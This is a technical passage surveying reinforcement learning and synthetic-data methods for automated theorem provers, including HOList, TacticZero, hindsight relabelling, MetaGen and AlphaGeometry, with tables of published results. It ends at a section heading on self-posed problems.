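The experiments ran in *HOList* (Bansal, Loos and colleagues, 2019), an environment that an overlapping Google team had built around HOL Light. It gives the agent a fixed menu of 41 tactics, many of which take a list of premises. For example, REWRITE_TAC rewrites the goal using the premises as equations, while MESON_TAC passes them to a built-in first-order prover. The menu leaves out tactics that need a formula as an argument, so the agent cannot name a witness for an existence claim.

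A tactic picked at random from 41 has at least a 2.4% chance of being the right one. A random list of 16 premises from roughly 10,000 candidates has only a 0.16% chance of including one particular premise, and about a 2.4 in a million chance of including two particular premises. Minimo, which starts from a handful of axioms, has no premise selection.

Before these experiments, premise selectors learned from human proofs. The method in *Learning-Assisted Automated Reasoning with Flyspeck* (2012) starts with the dependencies of each HOL Light theorem, the earlier results that its human proof used. Automatic provers then re-prove the theorems from those dependencies, often using fewer of them, and the selector also trains on the shorter lists. This process can repeat several times, much as in expert iteration, but the first round relies on the human dependencies. Gauthier and Kaliszyk (2015)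 brought the approach to HOL4 in *Premise Selection and External Provers for HOL4*. Bansal and colleagues wanted to do without the human dependencies.

### The loop and its two sources of premises

Their network comes from *Graph Representations for Higher-Order Logic and Theorem Proving* (Paliwal, Loos and colleagues, 2019). The network treats a formula as a graph in which repeated subexpressions share a node, and turns the graph into a vector. One part of the network ranks the 41 tactics for a goal, and another scores each premise by comparing its vector with the goal's. The premise vectors don't depend on the goal, so the prover can compute them in advance and run only the small comparison network for each candidate.

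The loop then works as follows:

1. Up to 2,000 provers attempt theorems from a training set of 10,214, with five minutes for each.
2. For each open goal, a prover applies the highest-ranked tactics with lists of 2 to 32 premises. It searches breadth-first, so it expands every goal at one depth before it goes deeper.
3. When a prover finds a proof, the system removes the premises that the proof did not need and adds the steps to the training data.
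4. The network trains on an equal mix of recent and older proofs. After every 4,000 training steps, the provers receive the updated network.

The important addition is in step 2. The network supplies only some of the premises on each list, and the tf-idf ranking (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a measure of word overlap, supplies the others. The standard formula gives a symbol t in a formula d the weight

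tf(t, d) · log( N / df(t) )

where tf(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in d, N is the number of formulas in the library, and df(t) is the number of formulas that contain t. Suppose that 15,000 of 19,262 formulas contain the equality sign and 60 contain the symbol for an orthogonal matrix. With natural logarithms, one occurrence of equality has a weight of 0.25 and one occurrence of the matrix symbol has a weight of 5.8. Each formula thus becomes a list of weights, and the retrieval method ranks premises by how closely their lists match the goal's. A goal about orthogonal matrices therefore brings up earlier theorems about orthogonal matrices, even if the network has never seen a proof. For variety, the system ignores each symbol with a probability of 10% when it chooses premises this way, though this made little difference.

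### Why extra premises do little harm

Mixing premises from two sources works only if a tactic still succeeds when many of the premises it receives are useless. Bansal and colleagues tested this by adding random premises to steps that had worked. With 32 extra premises, rewriting tactics still gave the same result more than 70% of the time. MESON was more sensitive to extra premises and tended to time out with more than 32. The agent can therefore test many candidate premises in one call without having to guess the exact list.

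The useless premises, however, would enter the training data as if they had helped, so the system prunes each step first. Working from the last premise to the first, it removes each one and reruns the tactic, and if the result is unchanged, it leaves that premise out for good. If a step succeeded with four premises and needed only the second, the network learns to score the second higher for such goals and the other three lower. Lowering their scores makes room on the next list for premises that had narrowly missed selection.

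### The stall, and what removed it

Bansal and colleagues ran the loop with and without human proofs, and with and without the added premises. "Final" in the table is the share of the 3,225 validation theorems that the last version of the network proved. "Cumulative" also counts theorems that any earlier version proved during regular spot checks. No version trained on these theorems.

| Training | Human proofs | Premises added by tf-idf | Final | Cumulative |
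|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, by Paliwal and colleagues | Yes | No | 49.95% | – |
| Loop | Yes | No | 59.5% | 68.2% |
| Loop | Yes | Yes | 59.9% | 69.1% |
| Loop | No | No | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| Loop | No | Yes | 56.3% | 64.2% |

The stalled loop had learned almost nothing about choosing premises. Bansal and colleagues found in *HOList* that a single call to the built-in first-order prover, without any premises, proves 6.1% of the same theorems. After 8 million training steps, the loop was less than one percentage point better. An untrained network picks premises more or less at random, so the loop mostly proves theorems that need no premises from the library. After pruning, those proofs contain few useful examples for training the premise scorer, and the next round proves the same theorems again. The loop proved only 7.3% of the theorems cumulatively, so it was not finding different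 theorems at different times.

The added premises made a difference of 49 percentage points when the training data contained no human proofs, but no real difference when it did (59.5% against 59.9%). Choosing premises by word overlap largely replaced human proofs as the network's source of examples of relevant premises.

The lead over pure imitation, 56.3% against 49.95%, is less clear-cut than it appears because the loop's final test also allowed a wider search. Paliwal and colleagues tried the five best tactics for each goal, with 20 premises. Bansal and colleagues allowed up to 20 tactic applications per goal and drew four premise lists for each tactic. Comparing Bansal and colleagues' loops with each other is cleaner.

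Bansal and colleagues also made one pass over the training set with random tactics and premises chosen by word overlap, which proved about 20% of the theorems. When they gave these proofs to a loop that added no premises of its own, it no longer stalled, so the original failure was largely a problem of getting started. But it levelled off below the loop that started with the same kind of seed proofs and kept adding premises. Continued exploration probably corrects mistakes that the network's own choices would not reveal, as with plCoP's overconfident policies.

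The other experiment used word overlap to choose all the premises, while the network still learned to choose tactics. This prover proved 43% of the theorems cumulatively, compared with 64% for the full loop. Word overlap is therefore useful for first guesses but much less effective than a trained selector, presumably because a useful lemma may share no rare symbols with the goal.

A single loop took five days and used more than 25 years of CPU time and 40 days of GPU time. Most of the work was running tactics, because one tactic call can take up to half a second, whereas a network prediction takes a few milliseconds.

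### Where the remaining ceiling comes from

The loop without human proofs reached 94% of the score of the loop that had them. Human proofs of all the training theorems raised the result by only 3.6 points, so Bansal and colleagues infer that missing proof data has little to do with why both loops stall near 60%. The limit must come from something else, such as the search algorithm or the network.

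Earlier results on the same benchmark make the network a plausible suspect. All of these networks trained on the same human proofs:

| Network | Validation theorems proved |
|---|---|
| WaveNet, which reads the formula as a string | 32.65% |
| Bag of words, which ignores the order of symbols | 37.98% |
| Graph network | 49.95% |

Changing how the network reads formulas added 17 points, far more than adding human proofs to the loop did. Paliwal and colleagues acknowledge that the graph network still used only the conclusion of a goal and ignored the local assumptions, which can be essential to the proof. The network also relied on the names mathematicians had given variables, which can still help a prover trained on the same library without human proofs. When the group replaced all variable names with x, which does not change what a formula means, the result fell from 49.95% to 37.36%.

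Breadth-first search is another likely limit, because the number of goals rises steeply with depth. If every goal had 14 successful tactic applications, each leaving one subgoal, the search would have 14 goals at the first level, 196 at the second and 2,744 at the third. The proofs that Paliwal and colleagues' best network found averaged 1.93 steps. Such a short proof can still involve a lot of reasoning, since one tactic may run a whole first-order prover, but theorems that need many separate decisions are harder to prove this way.

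However, the inference about data needs two qualifications. The loop with human proofs drew 70% of its training examples from them, and Bansal and colleagues report only this mixture, so a different one might have let the loop prove more theorems. Both loops also practised on the same 10,214 theorems. The experiment shows that more proofs of those theorems would probably not help much, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a larger or better-graded set.

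Recent work on Lean allows a more direct test of how much premise selection matters, although its selectors learn from human proofs. Zhu, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*, built a hammer, a tool that picks premises for a goal, sends them to an automatic prover and rebuilds the resulting proof inside the proof assistant. The library now offers 265,348 candidate premises. On 500 held-out theorems, the group compared no premises at all, several selectors, and the premises of the human-written proof:

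| Premises | Share of the needed premises among the top 32 | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 16.9% |
| MePo, a hand-designed selector | 42.1% | 27.5% |
| The group's largest learned selector | 72.7% | 33.3% |
| Those in the human proof | – | 43.0% |

Better premises lead to more proofs, and Zhu and colleagues found that omitting a needed premise is much more harmful than including an irrelevant one. But even with the premises from the human proof, the hammer failed on 57% of the theorems. Some needed induction or arithmetic, which its search tools don't support, and others used features of Lean's logic that don't translate well for the external prover. Perfect premise selection would not fix those failures. This supports Bansal and colleagues' view that a prover can stop improving for reasons other than proof data, although they studied a different system with different tactics.

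Choosing premises for a whole proof at once is harder still, because the lemmas that work together may come from distant parts of the library. *LeanSearch v2* (2026) tests this on 69 research-level theorems. Its retrieval system drafts a proof sketch, searches for lemmas and revises the sketch, and it recovers 46.1% of the required groups of premises within ten candidates. Selectors designed to work one step at a time recover 9.3%. Other search tools use the library's structure. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes one, LeanExplore, which ranks results partly by PageRank, a measure of how central each result is in the dependency network.

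### TacticZero and the choice of where to work

Bansal and colleagues trained a system to choose tactics and premises but fixed the search order in advance. TacticZero, the HOL4 agent of Wu and colleagues, also learns which unfinished proof to work on. Of its nine tactics, four take a list of theorems, two take a single theorem, two take no argument, and one, Induct_on, takes a term, which the agent picks from the variables in the goal. The agent chooses premises only from earlier theorems in the theories that the goal mentions.

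A state in TacticZero is a list of *fringes*. A fringe is a set of goals that would together prove the theorem, and different fringes represent different ways of getting there. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the trivial theorem p ∧ q ⇒ p ∧ q. Each action adds a fringe and keeps the old ones:

| Action | New fringe |
|---|---|
| Start | p ∧ q ⇒ p ∧ q |
| Split the goal with strip_tac | p ⇒ q ⇒ p, and p ⇒ q ⇒ q |
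| Apply Induct_on to p in the first goal | T ⇒ q ⇒ T, F ⇒ q ⇒ F, and p ⇒ q ⇒ q |
| Return to the fringe with two goals and apply simp to its first goal | p ⇒ q ⇒ q |
| Apply simp | Empty: the theorem is proved |

Splitting p into true and false had made things worse by leaving three goals instead of two. The older fringe was still in the list, so the agent could go back to it and use the simplifier instead. rlCoP could not undo a bigstep in this way.

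The agent chooses a fringe using a network that scores each goal by how easy it looks. It adds up the scores in each fringe and converts the sums into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the sum. If there are two fringes, with sums of 1.5 and 0.5, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Adding the scores is a simplification, because a goal with a positive score raises the fringe's total even though an extra goal can never make a fringe easier to finish.

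Within the chosen fringe, the agent always takes the first goal, since it has to prove all of them anyway. It picks a tactic and then the arguments one at a time, and each choice depends on the arguments already chosen. The probability of a complete action a is therefore a product:

π(a|s) = π(f|s) · π(t|s, g) · π(c₁|s, g, t) · π(c₂|s, g, t, c₁) · …

Here f is the fringe, g is its first goal, t is the tactic, and c₁, c₂ and so on are its arguments. With 1,000 candidate theorems, there are 10¹⁵ possible lists of five arguments, but this factorisation lets the network make five choices among 1,000 instead.

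### The REINFORCE update

Bansal and colleagues train their network to imitate successful steps. TacticZero instead adjusts its policy directly to increase the expected reward,

J(θ) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

where θ stands for the weights of the networks, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ = 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less.

Computing the gradient of J exactly would require summing over every possible proof attempt. The REINFORCE estimator, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, replaces the sum with a sample. J is the sum over all attempts τ of P(τ) · R(τ), the probability of the attempt times its total discounted reward. Since ∇P(τ) = P(τ) · ∇log P(τ), the gradient of J is the average of R(τ) · ∇log P(τ) over attempts that the agent actually makes. P(τ) is a product of the policy's probabilities and HOL4's responses. The responses do not depend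 on θ, so they drop out of the gradient. An action cannot affect earlier rewards either, and leaving those out gives

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₘ Gₘ · ∇log π(aₘ|sₘ) ], with Gₘ = γᵐ·rₘ + γᵐ⁺¹·rₘ₊₁ + …

Each update makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the return was positive and less likely if it was negative. If two tactics each had a probability of 0.5 and the agent's choice led to a return of 5, the update raises the score of the chosen tactic by 2.5 times the learning rate and lowers the other by the same amount. With a return of −5, the changes reverse.

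The logarithm turns the policy's product of probabilities into a sum, so the same return trains the choice of fringe, tactic and arguments together. This is convenient but imprecise, because if the agent picks the right tactic with the wrong premise, the update discourages both. Only many more attempts can show which choice was wrong.

The rewards also have to make up for the rarity of complete proofs:

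| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Proof of a theorem with an above-average success rate so far | 5 |
| Proof of any other theorem | 15 |
| No proof within 50 steps | −5 |
| A tactic closes a subgoal | 0.2 |
| A tactic produces new subgoals | 0.1 |
| Anything else, such as a timeout or no change | −0.1 |

The small rewards give the agent something to learn from even on theorems it has never proved. They could also teach it to produce subgoals for their own sake, and Wu and colleagues include the penalty of −5 partly to discourage this. The penalty does not quite cancel the incentive, because with the discount, an attempt that produced new subgoals at all 50 steps and then failed would still have a return just under 1. In practice such a run would be hard to keep up, since repeating a tactic on the same goal eventually changes nothing and brings a reward of −0.1 each time.

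An agent may find a difficult proof by luck and then fail to find it again for many rounds. TacticZero therefore stores the proofs it finds. When it fails on a theorem it has proved before, it replays one of the five most recent proofs and updates the policy as if it had just found it. This technically breaks REINFORCE's assumption that the attempts come from the current policy. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that replay worked well, but their ablations vary only the search strategy, so the effect of replay remains unmeasured.

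### TacticZero against the hammers

Wu and colleagues trained TacticZero for two weeks on a single GPU and tested it on 268 theorems it had not practised on. Each method had 10 seconds per theorem. TacticZero proved 132. The automatic provers E, Vampire and Z3 proved 68, 47 and 41 respectively when they received every candidate premise. Together, the three proved 112 when they used learned premise selection from HOL4's own hammer, the system of Gauthier and Kaliszyk. Only 61 theorems were proved by both TacticZero and the hammer. TacticZero alone proved another 71 and the hammer alone another 51, so the two approaches combined would have solved 183.

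The choice of theorems favours TacticZero, since Wu and colleagues kept only those provable with its nine tactics. The tactics include induction, which first-order provers do not normally attempt. There was no similar guarantee for the hammers, which also lost some theorems because HOL4 could not reconstruct the proofs they had found. The result shows that the agent had learned to use its own tactics well, but not that it would beat the hammers on an arbitrary part of the library.

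Wu and colleagues tested the learned search by replacing the choice of fringe with fixed rules while keeping the trained policies for tactics and arguments. The table shows the best variant of each kind.

| Search | Theorems proved | Mean steps to find a proof | Mean proof length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first, two best tactics per goal | 116 | 15.85 | 3.10 |
| Depth-first, three sampled tactics per goal | 96 | 9.71 | 6.21 |
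| Always the newest fringe | 112 | 11.07 | 6.94 |
| Learned | 132 | 11.72 | 5.00 |

With 50 steps and two tactics per goal, breadth-first search cannot find a proof longer than five steps, while the proofs found by the learned search averaged five. Depth-first search goes deeper but can back up only one level when it gets stuck. The learned search did better than both, but it had the advantage that the policies for tactics and arguments were trained alongside it and not alongside the fixed rules. Most of the agent's strength evidently comes from those policies, since always taking the newest fringe matched the three hammers combined.

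A typical successful proof took about 12 of the 50 permitted steps, so the step limit probably did not cut off many nearly complete proofs. Each tactic call was limited to 0.1 seconds, which ruled out heavy automation within a step.

### How the agent reads a formula

Lamont, Norrish and colleagues (2024), a team overlapping with the original one, retrained TacticZero in *BAIT* and found a different bottleneck. They used 948 of the original theorems for training and 237 for validation. The original agent proved 90.7% of the training theorems at least once, so it had little left to gain from practicing on them. It proved only 43.0% of the validation theorems, somewhat less than in the original experiment.

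The weak point was the encoder, the network that turns a formula into the numbers that all the other networks use. Wu and colleagues had trained it to compress and reproduce library statements and then kept it fixed. A network can learn to reproduce a formula without learning what the formula is about. When Lamont and colleagues looked for the nearest neighbour of a statement about subsets and unions, the old encoder returned a statement about surjective functions that contained neither. A graph network returned another statement about subsets.

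| Encoder | Training theorems proved at least once | Validation theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.7% | 43.0% |
| Transformer | 96.8% | 63.3% |
| Graph network | 96.2% | 64.6% |

The better encoders added only about six points on the training theorems but more than 20 on the unseen ones. This agent's training curve flattened mostly because it had run out of training theorems to prove, while poor encoding limited its performance on unseen theorems.

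Lamont and colleagues also pretrained the new encoders to predict which premises HOL4 theorems depend on, excluding the theorems that the agent would later try to prove. These dependencies come from human proofs in the library, so the improved agent no longer learned entirely without human proof data. The graph network and the transformer have quite different designs but finished within 1.3 points of each other, which suggests that the pretraining mattered at least as much as the architecture. A run with the new architectures and the old copying task would separate the two effects, but the comparison does not include one.

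## Making training data from failed searches and synthetic theorems

Bansal and colleagues could start their HOL Light training loop with proofs found by random tactics, but many problem sets are harder for an untrained prover. *Learning Equational Theorem Proving* (Piepenbrock, Heskes and colleagues, 2021) reports about 300 proofs from two million random attempts at a set of about 3,100 algebra problems. In *Proving Theorems using Incremental Learning and Hindsight Experience Replay* (Aygün, Orseau and colleagues, 2021), an untrained prover solved six of 143 problems in field theory.

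A prover that trains only on the proofs it finds has very little to learn from when most of its searches fail. Researchers have tried to get more data by reusing failed searches, generating new theorems from the axioms, and exploring problems similar to those the prover can already solve. These methods all produce plenty of examples, but they may not teach the prover much about the theorems that people want proved.

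### Relabelling a failed search

Hindsight relabelling treats each statement derived during a failed search as if it had been the target. Aygün and colleagues adapted the idea from general reinforcement learning to a first-order prover, and Poesia and colleagues also use it in Minimo.

Suppose the prover searches for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0, which is false. It does not handle equality, so we write Sum(x, y, z) for x + y = z and s(x) for the number after x.

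| Clause | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. Sum(x, 0, x) | Axiom: x + 0 = x |
| 2. ¬Sum(x, y, z) ∨ Sum(x, s(y), s(z)) | Axiom: if x + y = z, then x + s(y) = s(z) |
| 3. ¬Sum(2, 1, 0) | Negation of the conjecture |
| 4. Sum(x, 1, s(x)) | Clauses 1 and 2 |
| 5. ¬Sum(x, y, z) ∨ Sum(x, s(s(y)), s(s(z))) | Clause 2 with itself |

Clause 3 is a dead end because it could contradict clause 1 only if 1 were 0, and clause 2 only if 0 were the number after some other number. The prover can go on combining the other clauses until it runs out of time. But clause 4 holds for every x, and setting x = 2 gives 2 + 1 = 3. If the conjecture had been 2 + 1 = 3, its negation would have contradicted clause 4 immediately, so the failed search contains a proof of 2 + 1 = 3.

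Aygün and colleagues' system would use clause 4 as the new target in its general form. Clauses 1 and 2 become positive examples for that target because clause 4 descends from them. Clause 5 becomes a negative example because the derivation of clause 4 does not use it. A neural network learns from such examples to estimate whether a given clause will help reach a given target, and the prover uses these estimates to choose which clause to process next.

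Every derived clause can serve as a target. Some of them depend on the negated conjecture, so they need not be theorems of the domain, but the steps leading to them are still valid. The difficulty is that there are too many. A search that derives n clauses gives about n² pairs of a target and a helpful clause, and n can be in the thousands. Aygün and colleagues therefore sample targets by size, measured as the number of symbols s. Each size gets a share of the examples equal to

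w(s) = 1 / ln(s + e) − 1 / ln(s + e + 1)

Clauses of size 10 get about 1.1% of the examples and clauses of size 100 about 0.05%. The distribution favours small clauses because every refutation ends in the empty clause, which has size 0, but it declines slowly enough to include some very large ones. The sampling does not depend on whether a target is interesting or hard to derive.

Aygün and colleagues tested the method on 1,116 problems without equality from 20 domains of the TPTP library. They trained separate networks for each domain over seven days, with time limits of up to 51 minutes per attempt. A second version of the system learned only from proofs of the original problems. The table shows four of the problem sets and the overall total.

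| Problem set | Problems | No learning | Learning from proofs only | With hindsight | E, 1 hour | E, 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field theory (two sets) | 278 | 15 | 20 | 152 | 156 | 172 |
| Geometry (largest set) | 164 | 86 | 164 | 164 | 164 | 164 |
| Number theory (larger set) | 36 | 4 | 9 | 19 | 25 | 25 |
| All 20 domains | 1,116 | 490 | 753 | 949 | 935 | 972 |

In geometry, the untrained prover could solve half of the problems, and learning from proofs was enough to solve the rest. In field theory, the same method stalled almost at once. The medical domain was the extreme case. The untrained prover solved none of its nine problems, and learning from proofs alone made no progress, but the version with hindsight solved all nine. Since the two versions differed only in their training data, the experiment shows that a shortage of successes caused the stall in the latter two domains.

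This is consistent with plCoP improving when it discarded policy data from failed searches, because relabelled data pair steps with a target that those steps did reach.

The comparison with E is impressive, given that E derived clauses about 26 times faster, but it does not test the prover on problems it had not trained on. Aygün and colleagues count every problem solved at any point during training. They kept no separate test set, arguing that memorising old proofs would not help the system find new ones. The results also do not cover problems with equality, which include most of those from Mizar.

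### Running the rules forward

The same DeepMind group had first tried a different remedy in *Learning To Prove From Synthetic Theorems* (Aygün, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020). Their generator starts from the axioms of a domain and applies the resolution rule ten times. It picks each step at random, but every step after the first must use the clause just derived, which makes the derivation deeper. The final clause becomes a theorem that is certain to follow from the axioms.

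The group generated 25,000 training theorems for each of ten sets of axioms. An untrained prover proved as many of them as it could, and a network learned through supervised training to predict which clauses would appear in a proof. On a test of 606 human-written TPTP theorems, with five minutes for each, the untrained prover solved 255 and the best trained version 326.

The generator can only produce theorems whose conclusion is a single clause, which rules out those that introduce extra hypotheses or claim that something exists. *Training a First-Order Theorem Prover from Synthetic Data* (Firoiu, Aygün and colleagues, 2021) reports how many of the human theorems have this form. The table lists these counts next to the 2020 results.

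| Domain | Human theorems | Of a form the generator can produce | Solved without learning | Solved after synthetic training | Solved by E with its heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field theory | 183 | 177 | 15 | 43 | 125 |
| Geometry | 331 | 230 | 222 | 252 | 331 |
| Group theory | 10 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Knowledge representation | 41 | 40 | 4 | 11 | 38 |
| Number theory | 30 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
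| Set theory | 11 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 11 |

The form of the theorems only partly explains why transfer fails. Failure is expected in number theory, where the generator could not have produced 26 of the 30 theorems however long it ran. But training did not help in set theory either, although nearly all the theorems there have a form the generator can produce, and in field theory most theorems of that form remained unsolved. Ten random steps from the axioms seldom lead to the kind of statement a mathematician would write down.

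The knowledge that transferred to human theorems seems to have been fairly general. The best network in the 2020 experiment received only 38 numbers, mostly counts of literals, variables and distinct symbols, with no information about which symbols they were. A graph network that took the whole formula as input predicted the synthetic proofs better in nine domains out of ten, yet solved only 296 human theorems. It may have overfitted to the synthetic theorems, but it was also ten times slower, so the result doesn't establish that overfitting was the cause.

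Synthetic data still beat the available human data. The group trained another network on the human theorems that the untrained prover could solve, then tested it on the 351 that the prover could not. This network proved 45 of them, while the one trained on synthetic theorems proved 77. Having thousands more examples evidently helped more than having examples that resembled the test problems.

Firoiu and colleagues improved the generator by favouring small clauses and choosing its settings to make the theorems hard for E. They also trained the prover on its own proofs as it improved, which makes the process a reinforcement-learning loop, although they discarded failed attempts. This raised the share of human theorems solved from 42% without learning to 72%. The stronger of their two networks eventually solved close to 100% of the synthetic theorems in most domains, which left it little to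 learn from. Four more days of training did not improve the weaker one on any set of axioms.

Harder theorems might not have helped. Firoiu and colleagues point out that many mathematical statements are short, difficult and varied but uninteresting, such as those giving the prime factors of a particular large number. They suggest preferring theorems that turn out to be useful in proving others, but did not test this.

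Wang and Deng (2020), in *Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems*, tried to make synthetic theorems resemble human ones. Their generator, MetaGen, works in Metamath, where every proof step takes a known theorem and substitutes expressions for its variables. MetaGen combines such steps into longer proofs. It uses only hypotheses that occur in the library, because a false hypothesis such as 1 = 2 would make any conclusion provable.

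In one variant, MetaGen receives human-written statements without their proofs. It learns to generate theorems that resemble these statements through REINFORCE, which TacticZero also uses. The reward comes from a classifier that tries to tell the generated theorems from the human ones. Reinforcement learning trains the generator, while the prover learns by imitating the generated proofs.

| Training data for the prover | Theorems proved, out of 2,720 in the test set |
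|---|---|
| None | 219 |
| 300,000 proofs from a random generator | 346 |
| 300,000 proofs from the trained generator | 357 |
| 2,179 human proofs | 454 |
| 21,786 human proofs | 557 |

Most of the benefit came from having synthetic proofs at all. Teaching the generator to imitate human statements helped the prover prove only 11 more theorems, and a prover trained on 2,179 human proofs did far better than one trained on 300,000 synthetic ones. Even a simple baseline without any training proofs, which ranked premises by word overlap and used a language model of the statements, proved 312. A statement can look like human mathematics while its proof uses different steps. This may be why MetaGen did better when it could imitate human proof steps as well. Adding ten million of its theorems to the full set of human proofs raised the number of theorems proved from 557 to 600, compared with 565 for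 random ones.

### AlphaGeometry

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents AlphaGeometry, the best-known system trained without human demonstrations. Its language model learned from synthetic proofs through supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. Because the model never trained on the outcomes of its own attempts at a problem, AlphaGeometry has no learning loop that could stall. It does show that forward generation can work well in a suitable domain.

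The generator draws random diagrams, and a symbolic engine derives everything it can from each one, using geometric rules and linear equations about angles, lengths and ratios. For each conclusion, the system traces which premises the proof needed. Some proofs use points that the statement does not require. In one example, the engine proves that the line HA is perpendicular to BC using two such points, D and E. The system moves the construction of D and E from the problem into the proof, where it becomes an example of an auxiliary construction, an extra point or line that a person adds to a diagram to make a proof possible.

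This addresses the difficulty of choosing which points to add, which had seemed special to human proofs because the options are unlimited and the engine cannot invent any itself. Trinh and colleagues generated 100 million distinct theorems, of which 9 million needed auxiliary constructions. They trained a language model from scratch on the whole set, then trained it further on those 9 million. To solve a new problem, the engine first derives what it can. If that isn't enough, the model suggests a construction and the engine tries again.

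On 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the engine alone solved 14, the engine with hand-made rules for adding points solved 18, and AlphaGeometry solved 25. The synthetic theorems included nearly 20 of the 231 textbook and competition problems in a separate collection, but none of the 30 olympiad problems. Only about 0.05% of the synthetic proofs were longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof for an olympiad problem.

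Later work makes the learned model's contribution look smaller. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, combined existing symbolic methods, including one that turns a diagram into polynomial equations. Their system used no learning and solved only four fewer problems than AlphaGeometry. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, added points at random and, with a faster engine, solved 25 of the 30 problems. They also found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs relies on an unjustified assumption that three points lie on a line, which reduces its score to 24.

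Duan and colleagues then collected 409 problems with difficulty ratings from 1 to 7:

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | Hand-designed heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The comparison shows that a good score on the 30 olympiad problems is weak evidence that a system has learned where to add points, and that AlphaGeometry's success rate fell steeply as the problems became harder. It doesn't show that the suggestions from AlphaGeometry's model are no better than random ones, because the last two columns use the faster engine, which also has somewhat broader rules, and AlphaGeometry ran with a much narrower search than in its original test.

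AlphaGeometry failed on some olympiad geometry problems because its formal language could not express them, whatever data it was trained on. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the language to cover 88% of the problems set between 2000 and 2024, up from 66%, and the share solved rose from 54% to 84%. Among the problems each version could express, the share solved rose from about 82% to 95%. The new version also had a faster engine, more language models and harder synthetic problems, so the gain can't be attributed to the extended language alone.

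Reinforcement learning has since reached similar results with much less data. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes InternGeometry, an agent built on a large language model. It solved 44 of 50 olympiad problems after training on 13,000 examples, 0.004% of the number used for AlphaGeometry2. Most of the problems it failed to solve need calculations that symbolic geometry engines of this kind cannot express.

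### Getting more out of a few successes

In a small enough domain, a prover can generate practice problems from those it has already solved. Kusumoto, Yahata and Sakai did this in *Automated Theorem Proving in Intuitionistic Propositional Logic by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), for a logic with no quantifiers, in which "A or not A" does not hold automatically. They had 2,000 training theorems. Whenever the current policy proved one, the system explored the goals around it breadth-first, applying every permitted rule, and ran the policy on each goal. A goal that the policy proved in n steps received the value 0.95ⁿ, and one it failed to prove received 0. A graph network learned to predict these values, and the next policy chose the steps that led to the highest predicted values.

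The extra goals made the difference between progress and collapse. The table shows the share of training theorems that each successive policy proved:

| Policy | Initial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With extra goals | 41% | 64% | 85% | 86% | 86% |
| Without extra goals | 41% | 24% | 25% | 24% | 14% |

Without them, the network learned from so few examples that each new policy was worse than the hand-written rule it had started from. Training that included them levelled off after two rounds. These policies could not backtrack, so a single wrong step might make a proof attempt fail, but Kusumoto and colleagues did not test whether this caused the plateau. The method also needs some initial successes, because it generates nothing from theorems the policy cannot prove.

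With backtracking, the final prover solved 84% of 1,000 new theorems in ten seconds each, compared with 52% for tauto, a tactic for this logic in the proof assistant Coq. Here the practice problems resembled the test problems because Kusumoto and colleagues generated both sets at random with the same program. The test formulas were mostly longer, so what the prover learned carried over to larger problems, but the experiment doesn't show how well it would prove theorems that people find interesting. The one human-made library they considered had only 128 provable theorems. The benchmark was also not hard for every prover, since fCube, which uses a different calculus, proves most of these theorems within milliseconds.

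Piepenbrock and colleagues used theorems from research on the Abelian Inner Mapping conjecture, a leading open question about loops, which are structures like groups but without the associative law. Their agent proves an equation by rewriting it until both sides are the same. At each step it chooses from 177 actions, which apply known equations or move a cursor to another part of the formula.

The system generated no new theorems. It started from about 300 proofs found by chance, kept only the shortest known proof of each theorem, and trained on all solved theorems equally often, because otherwise long, meandering proofs would have supplied most of the examples. It also tried unsolved theorems five times as often as solved ones. After 100 rounds of 10,000 attempts, it had proved about 2,500 of the 3,100 training theorems.

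A simpler task shows how much the choice of proofs to imitate can matter. The agent had to calculate sums and products using only the basic equations for addition and multiplication, and it received 400 harder problems each time it mastered the current ones. Four standard reinforcement-learning algorithms never got past the second batch. An agent that imitated the shortest proofs got through all roughly 5,000 problems in 40 rounds. Piepenbrock and colleagues suspect that the standard algorithms failed because they depend on a value function, which is hard to learn when rewards are so rare. The agent that imitated the shortest proofs then solved 98% of somewhat harder test problems, but only 77% of the hardest ones.

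The agent proved 70.2% of algebra theorems that it had not trained on, with a limit of 60 seconds each. Waldmeister, a specialised prover for equations, proved 65.5%, E proved 80.2% and Prover9 proved 83.3%. Prover9 had an advantage because the theorems came from earlier work with that program. With two seconds per theorem, Prover9 proved 74.6% by itself, but 84.1% when the agent spent the first of those seconds rewriting the goal and passed the resulting equations to Prover9 as lemmas.

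## Agents that pose their own theorems

The provers described so far mostly trained on statements that people had written, or on synthetic theorems from a generator that did not adjust to the prover's ability. Minimo, a system by Poesia and colleagues, receives only the axioms and poses its own problems. It learned to pose statements that were harder for it to prove, but many of the hard ones were long-winded versions of easy ones.

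### Why the problems should be provable but hard

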